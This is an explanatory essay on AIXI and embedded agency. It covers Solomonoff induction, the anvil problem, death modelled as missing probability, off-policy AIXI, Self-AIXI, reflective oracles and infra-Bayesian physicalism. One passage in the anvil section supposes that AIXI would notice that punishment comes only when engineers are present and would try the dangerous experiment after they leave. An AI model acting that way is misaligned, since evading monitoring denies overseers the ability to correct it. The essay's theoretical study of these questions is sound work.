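The volunteers in the drug trials could consider how much they resembled earlier users, but Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI cannot compare itself with anyone in this way. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an optimal learning agent. AIXI is a useful test case because it would need more computing power than any real machine could have. If it can't apply to itself what it observes happening to others, the reason isn't a shortage of data or computing time.

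### How AIXI predicts and chooses

AIXI predicts by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction considers every program that a universal computer can run, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The weight of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal computer, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. The condition $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$. The probability that the symbol $y$ follows $x$ is $M(xy)/M(x)$.

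Suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated fifty times. A 30-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 38-bit program prints 01 fifty times and then only zeros. Both fit the data, but the longer program has $1/2^8 = 1/256$ of the shorter one's weight. If the next two bits are 01, they rule out the longer program, and if they are 00, they rule out the shorter one.

Over the long run, Solomonoff's method does worse than any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount. If the best rule for some data takes 1,000 bits to write down, that rule needs at most about 1,000 bits' worth of better predictions to outweigh the others. But no computer can run a predictor this good. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can run that predictor, print the symbol to which it gives the lower probability, and repeat this forever. The predictor will then keep failing on a computable sequence.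 Since Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence, it can't be computable.

AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. Its hypotheses are now programs that take actions as input and print percepts. Writing $a_{1:m}$ for the actions from step 1 to step $m$, and $e_{1:m}$ for the percepts, the weight of the percepts given the actions is

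$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and AIXI chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

The horizon, $m$, is the last step that counts. Each sum runs over the possible percepts, and each maximum picks the best action given everything that has happened by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

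Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, pressing the left button earns 1 point and pressing the right button earns nothing. Under the longer one, left earns nothing and right earns 3 points. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left. If right earned 5 points instead of 3 under the longer program, its expected reward would be 1.0, and AIXI would press right even though the longer program is less likely.

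AIXI is optimal in the sense that it earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains AIXI along these lines and treats its uncomputability as the main difficulty. Bensinger and Yudkowsky think AIXI would go wrong even if somebody could run it.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

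A computer can calculate each of AIXI's hypotheses or approximate it from below, but it can do neither for AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true description of that environment is therefore not among its hypotheses.

Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Running them all takes roughly $t\cdot2^l$ steps, which for $l = 1000$ is more than $10^{300}$ times the limit for any one program. AIXItl exceeds that limit and is also longer than $l$ bits, so, like AIXI, it is not among its own hypotheses.

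Xia, who defends AIXI in the dialogue, replies that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complicated as one, and that mathematicians reason about uncomputable things all the time. AIXI could likewise have an approximate model of the machine that runs it, accurate down to the position of each chip.

The form of the hypotheses is harder to overcome. Each one takes AIXI's actions as input, so the actions always come from outside the world that the program describes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) acknowledge this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is simulating him. However much AIXI learns about the machine it runs on, it has no hypothesis in which that machine chooses its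 actions.

AIXI's link to its percepts is just as rigid. Cai, the agent among the coloured tiles, could wonder whether a gray tile to the north looked cyan, but AIXI can't revise its one bridge, which is that it perceives whatever the program prints.

### The extra bits needed to predict an ending

Suppose someone finds the computing power to run AIXI, installs it in a laboratory, and rewards it for scientific discoveries. It learns a good deal about metal, gravity and cameras. Yudkowsky's worry, known as the anvil problem, is that one day it will drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens.

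Consider two programs that agree about everything AIXI has observed. One goes on printing percepts after the anvil lands, perhaps a black picture or noise. The other is the same except for a clause that ends the output on impact. If that clause takes 20 bits, the second program has

$$2^{-20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

of the weight of the first. Evidence could overcome odds of a million to one, but every observation before the impact fits both programs equally well. The odds are therefore unchanged when AIXI has to decide.

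Odds of one in a million are long enough to affect what AIXI does. If rewards are at most 1 point per step and 100,000 steps remain before the horizon, AIXI would lose at most 100,000 points from an ending. At those odds, the expected loss is at most a tenth of a point, so AIXI would drop the anvil for any discovery that it expected to be worth more than that.

Xia suggests giving the programs a special symbol for death. Rob, Bensinger's spokesman, answers that this changes nothing, because a program that prints a new symbol also needs extra bits. Xia then asks about a sequence such as 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which we would naturally expect to continue with 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Rob grants that a simple program can run down to an endless null output. But he doubts that AIXI's experiences just before the impact would look like that, since they will be a long and complicated record in which every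 run of zeros has so far ended.

Xia's more practical idea is that the engineers could train AIXI by lowering its reward whenever it lifts something heavy over its own case. Rob replies that this would teach AIXI what its engineers consider dangerous rather than what is dangerous. AIXI might also suspect that a large reward follows the impact, as in the gamble on the right-hand button, and small punishments would not deter it from finding out. It would also notice that punishments come only when someone is near the punishment button, so a good experimenter in its position would try the anvil after the engineers had gone home.

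But the claim that an ending always requires extra bits has a gap. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo argues that the dialogue overlooks programs that print a finite number of percepts and then hang without ever halting. For example, a program might simulate the physics of the laboratory and get each percept by looking up the voltage on a particular wire. Once the anvil has flattened the wire, the program may search for it forever, even though it contains no clause about endings. In this case, a program that continues to print percepts needs the extra bits, to specify what AIXI would perceive without a wire.

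So 20 bits could count for or against dropping the anvil, depending on how the shortest accurate program produces AIXI's percepts. Neither side has worked out what that program looks like for a world like ours. AIXI might drop the anvil, but nobody has proved that it would.

### Damage and upgrades

In the discussion under Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), a commenter called V_V separated two difficulties that the anvil problem combines. The first is learning in an environment where a single mistake is fatal. Every learner has this problem, and V_V doubted that it has a general solution without supervision or some prior knowledge of the environment. The second is predicting the effects of actions that change the agent. Bensinger replied that he cares about more than survival and wants an agent that can learn anything useful about the physical conditions of its own thinking.

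Memory loss is a better test of this than death. Suppose a magnet near the hardware would wipe half of AIXI's memory without affecting its camera. To evaluate this, the action rule takes a maximum over actions at every later step, given the *complete* history. It averages over what the world might do but assumes that AIXI will always choose the best action. The rule therefore cannot account for a later AIXI that has forgotten half its history and chooses badly.

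Upgrades raise the same problem in reverse. AIXItl would make better choices with twice the computing time, but its plans don't represent its future self as a better chooser than its present self, so it has no proper reason to seek the extra time. In his *Responses*, Wyeth agrees that AIXI does not improve its own code, but says an optimal agent doesn't need to. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build an approximation, since any approximation would have room to improve.

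AIXI's defenders can argue that it can learn about the effects of damage. Suppose that after the magnet, the left arm moves whenever AIXI chooses to move the right. This world is another computable environment, so AIXI can learn about it as it learns about anything else. The same is true if the magnet scrambles AIXI's choices completely, provided a program could do the scrambling.

AIXI might therefore correctly predict what it will see itself do, but its hypotheses would still describe a clear-headed chooser whose machine no longer carries out its choices. A person who predicted the effects of a hallucinogen this way would expect to stay sober and watch his body talk nonsense. He might correctly predict everything he would say but not what saying it would be like.

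### Watching a twin, and a room full of twins

Suppose the anvil falls instead on another machine, physically identical to AIXI's own. A person in AIXI's position would take this as a warning. Rob says that two such agents could never draw direct inferences from each other's computations to their own. AIXI keeps receiving percepts after its twin is crushed, and the sight of the flattened box is one more percept for its programs to account for.

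A commenter under the dialogue proposed a harder test. Several AIXItls share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each can read the others' observations and rewards through a cable. After enough time, the simplest program that accounts for all this data might be one that computes every machine in the same way, including the one reading. If an anvil is then dropped on one machine, the others see its observations and rewards turn to garbage and conclude that they should avoid anvils.

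With a single twin behind glass and no cable, AIXI has no record of what the twin perceives, so it can't learn how a machine's percepts depend on its physical state. The cable provides that record, much as drug users do when they describe their trips.

Simplicity also supports the commenter's view. A program could use one routine to work out what each of ten machines perceives from its hardware and surroundings. Exempting AIXI's own machine would take an extra clause. If that clause takes 20 bits, the exemption starts at odds of about a million to one against, and observations made before anything has happened to AIXI's machine can't improve those odds. The argument that made an ending look improbable now makes it improbable that AIXI would come through unharmed.

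This seems enough to keep AIXI away from the anvil, at least if the garbage on the cable included low rewards. AIXI would only have to expect a stream of noise and zeros from the cable, which it could do without believing that it could die.

A program handles the tenth machine's choices differently from those of the other nine. To predict what the nine will do, it has to compute their decisions, and if they really are AIXItls it can do so only roughly, because they exceed the limits on length and time. It receives the tenth machine's decisions as input instead of computing them. Wyeth uses this difference in his *Responses* to answer the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that AIXI would discover that physics fully explains its actions and conclude that its choices make no difference. The record of AIXI's own choices already explains its machine's behavior perfectly, so a program gains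 nothing by also deriving those choices from the machine's circuits.

Suppose someone floods one machine's processor with noise. The others might still learn something from watching it play chess badly. A program could model noise as a fault that garbles a machine's moves, and apply the same fault to all ten machines, so that AIXI would expect noise to garble its own moves too. But AIXI would expect the fault to change its moves only after it had chosen them.

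Rob is therefore right that AIXI can't directly infer anything about its own thinking from its twin's. It does seem able to make an indirect inference, from the twin's percepts and behaviour to its own future percepts, though it might not actually do so. The commenter's story is plausible, but no theorem supports it. The usual proofs that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and in a room with other AIXIs it isn't.

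### Missing probability as the chance of death

Hutter and two colleagues at the Australian National University found death in AIXI's mathematics without adding a symbol for it. Because some programs print a few percepts and then hang, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. For an environment $\mu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

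$$L_\mu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h,a).$$

If the only two percepts that could follow a jump have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the remaining 0.2 is the probability of death. Death here means that no further percept arrives, so an agent that acts only in response to percepts never acts again.

They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave and in which every reward is zero. Both an ending and a string of zeros add nothing to the sum of future rewards. An agent can therefore take death into account without explicitly representing it.

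Because death counts as zero reward, an agent that already knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards can't be negative and some available action has a value above zero. If all its rewards are negative, it will seek death as soon as it can. Suppose the agent expects 0.6 points per step on a scale from 0 to 1, so that it would lose 0.6 per step by dying. Subtracting 1 from every reward ordinarily makes no difference to what an agent should do, but this agent would now expect $-0.4$ per step, and zero would be an improvement. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safeguard, by building an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so.

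Their theorems about learning bear more closely on the twins. Any environment that carries some risk of death can be made deathless by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts until they add up to 1. The two versions agree about everything the agent might see and differ only in whether it can die. Martin and colleagues prove that, on any history, AIXI's belief in the deadly version relative to the deathless one never rises, because the only event that would favour the deadly version is the agent's own death, from which it learns nothing. If AIXI goes on living, its estimate of the chance that its next step will kill it tends to zero, whatever the real risk.

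This holds for any history, including one in which AIXI watches a hundred twins being crushed. Such observations can never make it favour a world in which it can die over an otherwise identical world in which it cannot.

The theorem doesn't make twins worthless as evidence, however, because it leaves open where the two versions start. The deathless version consists of the deadly one plus instructions for scaling up the probabilities. If these add 20 bits, AIXI begins with odds of a million to one on the deadly version. Watching the twins could then persuade it that it lives in a world where anvils end streams of percepts, with or without the scaling, and it would bring those odds with it. For illustration, suppose that each step really carries a 1% risk of death:

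| Steps survived | Chance of surviving that long | Odds on the deadly version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1,050,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 384,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 45 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 540 million | 1 to 510 |

The odds become even after about 1,380 steps, but only one agent in a million survives that long. Most such agents would die with a fairly accurate view of the danger, so the theorem is alarming mainly for the few that survive through extreme luck.

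An agent that avoids a danger never becomes falsely confident that it would survive it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment where one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so surviving a jump never weakens its belief that jumping would kill it. They conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

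These results show that, contrary to Bensinger, AIXI can assign a probability to its own ending. They don't show that it would assign a high probability to the anvil ending it. That probability still depends on whether its ending or its continuation takes more bits to describe.

Hutter has since become less committed to the 2016 interpretation, which treated the missing probability as AIXI's forecast of its own death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. They calculate expected utilities with Choquet integrals, a tool for averaging when the probabilities are incomplete, and recover the standard way of valuing the future as a special case. Roughly, such a rule can count the unassigned share at the worst value it might take. When no reward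 can be negative, that value is zero, and the agent behaves as it would if the missing share were death. But an agent with negative rewards would have no reason to seek out the missing share, because its worst possible value is below zero.

### Electrodes and an agent that checks its own moves

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself. Hutter argues that people believed in immaterial souls for centuries and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, which weakens the comparison because pain protects them from much damage whatever they believe about souls. Wyeth grants in his *Responses* that evolution probably used pain as a patch. The protection pain gives also weakens Rob's suggestion that people avoid anvils because they understand that their minds are physical.

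People eventually discovered that thought is physical, partly through interventions. When a surgeon puts an electrode into a patient's brain, the patient's behaviour changes. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery, until they noticed that they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen.

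On the simpler definition, AIXI accepts the record of its past actions and chooses the best actions it can from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over the game controller from a friend who has been playing badly. Suppose an electrode makes AIXI's arm swing right when its action rule would have selected left. AIXI finds "right" in the record and treats it as the player would treat a friend's poor move, which is not evidence about the rules of the game. AIXI therefore learns nothing about electrodes from it.

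Wyeth's alternative, off-policy AIXI, ignores the record and works out again what it should have done. If $\pi$ is AIXI's rule for turning histories into actions, the recomputed action at step $t$ is

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\cdots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}),$$

where the percepts $e$ are the real ones and each $a^*$ is itself recomputed. Suppose AIXI can also see its own arm. When the electrode is on, the recomputed action is "left" and the camera shows the arm going right. Something in the environment must be changing its actions, and AIXI can look for the law that governs the change.

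When nobody is interfering, the recomputed action always matches what the camera shows. A program that predicted the arm's movements from the hardware's physics would do worse, so AIXI goes on treating its choices as the cause of its movements. The physics is useful only when the electrode is on, so AIXI can use it then and rely on its choices the rest of the time.

Wyeth proves that this agent copes with tampering as well as AIXI copes with any environment. Let $f$ be the rule by which the tampering turns intended actions into actual ones. Compare off-policy AIXI in an environment $\mu$, with $f$ corrupting its actions, and an untouched AIXI in an environment $\mu_f$ that has the corruption built into it. Each sequence of percepts is equally likely in both cases, so the two agents can expect the same total reward:

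$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi}_{\mu_f}.$$

Here $V$ is expected reward, $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the off-policy agent, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is that agent after tampering.

Wyeth's argument about anvils is less formal than the theorem, which doesn't mention them. Engineers first show AIXI plenty of data about the outside world and interfere with its hardware in harmless ways. AIXI learns that the interference follows the laws of physics. Those laws imply that an anvil would cause interference that never ends, possibly with zero reward forever after, so AIXI leaves the anvil alone. It has learnt that the hardware can disrupt its choices, but it still does not believe that its choices come from the hardware.

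The argument assumes careful engineers, a very good approximation of AIXI, and tampering that follows a computable rule. An approximation that gained computing time might judge its earlier choices poor and attribute them to interference that more computing time removes. It would then seek more computing time, but Wyeth has not been able to prove that this happens. He also doesn't think the agent can do anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from being a particular observer among many.

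Off-policy AIXI learns about its hardware from what engineers do to it, not by noticing that it resembles anyone. Wyeth doubts that it could come to suspect it was part of the universe merely from seeing that computers exist. It has in effect improved the direct route, like a person who takes a very small dose of a new drug, watches what his hands do, and extrapolates. This method works for changes that can be made in small, reversible amounts, but someone considering an irremovable implant would still have to look at other patients.

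AIXI could perhaps combine the two kinds of evidence. From a few electrodes tampering with its chips, it could learn that their physics affects its movements, which it could not learn by watching alone. It could then study other machines with the same chips and apply what it found to its own. The mathematics doesn't seem to rule this out, though Wyeth proves nothing about it.

### Treating one's own actions as something to explain

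More recent work challenges the assumption that AIXI's actions come from outside. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness failures examines a variant called joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies Solomonoff induction to all of it. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence. When it acts, programs that predicted the action gain weight and so have more influence on what it expects to perceive. In the room of ten machines, a program that computed every machine's choices with one routine would now gain weight for predicting the tenth machine's choices too.

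Researchers had generally assumed that this design would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter investigated whether it does. They used about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. Some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from reliably learning this. Ordinary AIXI learns it easily because it doesn't predict the actions. The failure comes from actions that no program can predict, which disturb the weights of the programs meant to predict the percepts.

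The result is less damaging than it sounds because the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, whereas joint AIXI picks its own and may never form one of the bad sequences. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 also lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter could not prove the same for environments that involve chance, and they don't know whether joint AIXI behaves sensibly when it chooses its own actions. They think a different design is neater, in which the set of hypotheses is enlarged until it includes the agent.

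## Artificial agents designed to include themselves in their picture of the world

Several researchers have tried to design an agent that can include itself among the things it reasons about, which AIXI cannot do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles and, following Bensinger, suggests that such an agent might keep three things separate: what it knows about itself by introspection, hypotheses about the universe, and bridge hypotheses that connect the two. It would also need a prior, a starting probability for every combination of physics and bridge. The prior has to cover both because, as Cai's colours showed, a complication in one can replace a complication in the other.

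Demski and Garrabrant are not sure that this is the right structure, and it is certainly not how they imagine babies learning. Each hypothesis also describes the world as if from outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere. That may be an odd way for an agent to describe a world it is inside.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked how to properly state the prediction problem for an agent inside its environment. Solomonoff's problem is well posed because it specifies which environments the predictor might face, how to score its predictions, and how much weight each environment gets. Soares tried to specify the same things for an agent inside its environment and could not settle any of them. The environments should be those that contain the agent, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain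 an algorithm. Scoring is unclear because the agent can change what it has to predict, for instance by building new sensors. The weights should favour simple environments, but simplicity is hard to define before deciding what counts as a possible environment.

His Heating Up game shows that AIXI's framework leaves out the physical effects of an agent's own computation. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can enter a code that opens the box and take them all, but working out the code requires an enormous computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. AIXI's hypotheses take only the agent's actions as input. An agent that worked out the code and an agent that had it written down would enter the same code, but only the first would overheat.

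A commenter on So8res's LessWrong post *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), which presented the report, asked why sensors on the agent's own hardware would not be enough. Such sensors would help, since the agent could learn when it tends to get hot. But each reading arrives after the thinking that caused it, and the agent's hypotheses still cannot represent thinking as a cause.

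To compare the proposed repairs, suppose that two robots run the same program. Engineers install a chip in the second robot, and the first sees it turn left at junctions where it used to turn right. Can the first robot learn from this what the same chip would do to it? None of the theorems discussed below is about such a pair, so we have to infer the answer for each design from how it makes predictions.

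### Reflective oracles

Two AIXIs face the first obstacle, because neither has the other among its hypotheses. If two equally powerful agents each try to predict the other by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to what the other players actually do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example. In each round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to use a strategy of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where $t$ may be infinite. If the players are Bayesian, each one's best strategy also has this form, so both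 players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to the strategies each player considers possible, the best strategy is no longer among them.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this with reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer could not answer alone. A reflective oracle can be asked whether a program $T$, given an input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability of outputting 1 is above $p$, the oracle must answer yes, and if the probability of outputting 0 is above $1-p$, it must answer no. Otherwise, it may answer either way or at random.

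The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $1-q$ is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes, so $q=1$ and $1-q=0$, which is a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ is below one half, the oracle must always answer no, so $q=0$ and $1-q=1$, which is also a contradiction.
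- If $q$ is exactly one half, the oracle breaks no rule.

The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors and has the same solution. If each player could predict the other's move, each would change their own, so the stable outcome is for both to choose at random.

Reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm that gets ever closer to one, although there is no way to tell how close it has come. Programs with access to such an oracle can follow every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for agents that are uncertain which of these programs they face. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other equally powerful Bayesian agents.

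The first robot could therefore predict the second exactly, with or without the chip, whereas an AIXI could predict another AIXI only roughly. But the first robot would still be a Cartesian agent. Its environment consists of the game and the *other* players, and its own actions come from outside that environment. In the version in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), each player also assumes that the others' strategies are drawn independently. So the first robot can learn that chips redirect wheels, and may expect a chip to redirect its own, but it learns nothing about how a chip would change how it chooses.

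The theorems about learning have a drawback for anyone considering an irreversible change, because the agents they describe may learn about such a change by making it. Leike and colleagues prove that agents in an unknown game will eventually play strategies that are nearly the best replies to one another if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. An ordinary Bayesian agent may never learn to act optimally, because it avoids actions that might do permanent harm and so never finds out whether they would. A robot that used Thompson sampling might well learn about the chip by drawing a hypothesis on which the chip is very beneficial and having it installed.

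Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to the original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known, repeated game, and they provide one. Both papers assume that agents have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant consider this a major limitation, and the Heating Up game shows why, since thinking has no downside for such an agent.

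### Self-AIXI and the forecast from one's own record

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace AIXI's assumption that it will always choose well with a prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, considers many possible environments $\nu$, with probabilities $w$, and also many possible descriptions $\pi$ of its own behaviour, with probabilities $\omega$. After a history $h$ it chooses

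$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the reward to expect from taking action $a$ now and behaving as $\pi$ describes from then on, in environment $\nu$.

Suppose a robot can stay outside a maze and earn 5 points, or enter it and earn 10 if it keeps choosing well and nothing if it chooses badly. AIXI assumes it will choose well, so it values the maze at 10 and enters. Self-AIXI estimates the probability that it will choose well. If that probability is 0.9, it values the maze at 9 and enters. If it is 0.4, it values the maze at 4 and stays outside. Self-AIXI can therefore plan around its own future mistakes, which AIXI could not do when a magnet could wipe its memory.

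But Self-AIXI learns about its own behaviour only from its own behaviour. After each action $a$, it revises the probability of a self-description by the rule

$$\omega(\pi\mid h,a)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)},$$

where $\zeta$ is the average prediction of all the descriptions. The rule doesn't mention anyone else's actions. When the second robot turns left, the first robot receives this as a percept, which changes $w$ and leaves $\omega$ alone.

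One possible self-description does connect the first robot's prediction to what happened to the second: "carry on as usual, but if the chip is installed, turn the way the last robot with this chip turned". Once the second robot has turned left, this description predicts that the first robot would turn left too. But watching the second robot does not make the description any more probable. "Carry on as usual" is shorter and has predicted the first robot's actions equally well, so the first robot will mostly expect the chip to change nothing. It is using the direct route, predicting from its own past, which contains no evidence about the chip.

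Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually expects as much reward as AIXI would. The proof depends on a technical condition about how the agent's errors behave when it departs from its usual policy, and they conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it. The proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers, and they left the choice of a suitable set to future work. Wyeth and colleagues have since used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments, and Self-AIXI's did better in three and equally well in two. These results support self-prediction as a substitute for planning, but they don't show whether self-prediction still works after the predictor changes.

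### Predicting oneself and others together

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google remove the separation between the two sets of probabilities in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe and predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so what the agent learns about others can change what it expects of itself. They summarize the principle as "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations", which is close to the similarity assumption.

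Suppose that, before either robot has a chip, the first robot thinks that each of them is equally likely to turn left or right with one. If it treats the two robots as independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. When the second robot turns left with its chip, the probability that the first would also turn left is still 0.5.

Now suppose the first robot considers universes in which a single rule governs both robots' responses to the chip, and others in which each robot has its own rule. If a second rule takes two more bits to describe, the universes with separate rules get a quarter of the weight of those with a shared rule. The probability of a shared rule is then 0.8, and the probability of separate rules, which agree half the time by chance, is 0.2.

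| | Second robot turns left | Second robot turns right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot would turn left | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| First robot would turn right | 0.05 | 0.45 |

When the second robot turns left, the first robot's probability of turning left rises from 0.5 to $0.45/0.50 = 0.9$. If the second rule took ten bits, the probability would be 0.9995.

Meulemans and colleagues prove the general point behind this example. If simpler universes get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, an agent's own policy and its environment always carry some information about each other, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. They suggest that real agents might be similar because they have a common origin, like two systems built from one base model or two animals that share genes, or because they arrived at the same solution to the same task.

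Unlike the earlier designs, this one has a prior that by itself lets the first robot learn how the chip would affect its choices. The robot can also test whether the two robots are similar. If they had responded in opposite ways to an earlier software update, the universes with a shared rule would have lost weight, and the second robot's left turn would be weaker evidence. But at ten bits or more, the starting odds strongly favour a shared rule, so if the robots differ in some way that has never affected their behaviour, such as the wiring of an unused socket, the first robot will be confidently wrong.

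The guarantees don't rule this out. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, and they use reflective oracles to build a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes every computable universe. But the predictions are only guaranteed to converge along the history the agent lives through. A robot that declines the chip never finds out whether its forecast was right, and one that accepts it may do so before its predictions have become accurate.

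These agents also draw conclusions about others from their own choices. If two copies of one agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses the action that would be the best news, whether or not the action causes the good result. This reasoning can go wrong with the chip in the way Holland warned about. If engineers mostly install chips in faulty robots, a robot may treat accepting one as evidence that it is faulty and refuse a chip that would help.

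### Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the programs a universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel use hypotheses that describe the world from no one's point of view. They object that Cartesian agents give too much weight to events that are simple only from the agent's own point of view. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. "All the pixels are black" takes very few bits to say, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever the picture goes black is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. In a description of the world in terms of particles, the towel and the camera have no special status, and a law that mentioned them would be extremely long.

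Each hypothesis an infra-Bayesian physicalist agent holds is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and what every program would output if someone ran it. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes the agent as knowing its own source code and finding itself by searching the universe for places where that code is running. If the code is running somewhere with a certain input, the agent should expect to observe that input.

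This requires a test for whether a universe runs a program. Roughly, it does if the physical world would differ depending on the program's output. Kosoy's example is a robot that wonders whether it will see a red room. The robot first supposes that its program, given a red room as input, outputs "lift the left hand", and then supposes that it outputs "lift the right hand" instead. If a hypothesis implies different physical worlds in the two cases, then the robot sees a red room under that hypothesis.

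The test can also give an intermediate result. Suppose a lamp is red with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0 and 0.3 if it outputs 1, and is otherwise green. The two distributions overlap by $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.4.

Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform applies this test to a whole hypothesis. It takes the joint belief about physics and programs and adds a record of which facts about the programs have left a trace in the physical world. To test a program's output, one changes it while keeping the physical state fixed. If the hypothesis still allows the result, the output has left no trace.

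Kosoy says that this degenerates under ordinary probability, so that nearly every program counts as running. Suppose a hypothesis gives each output of a program a probability of one half, and the output has no physical effect. Changing the output to 0 throughout puts all the probability on 0, but the hypothesis allowed only a half. The hypothesis therefore rules out the result, so the program counts as running even though nothing in the world depends on it.

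The remedy is Knightian uncertainty, which means not settling on a single probability. If the hypothesis allows every probability from 0 to 1, then "certainly 0" and "certainly 1" are both allowed, and the program correctly counts as one that the universe may not be running. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's general theory of reasoning with such sets of probabilities. An agent that follows it picks the action whose *worst* expected result across the set is best.

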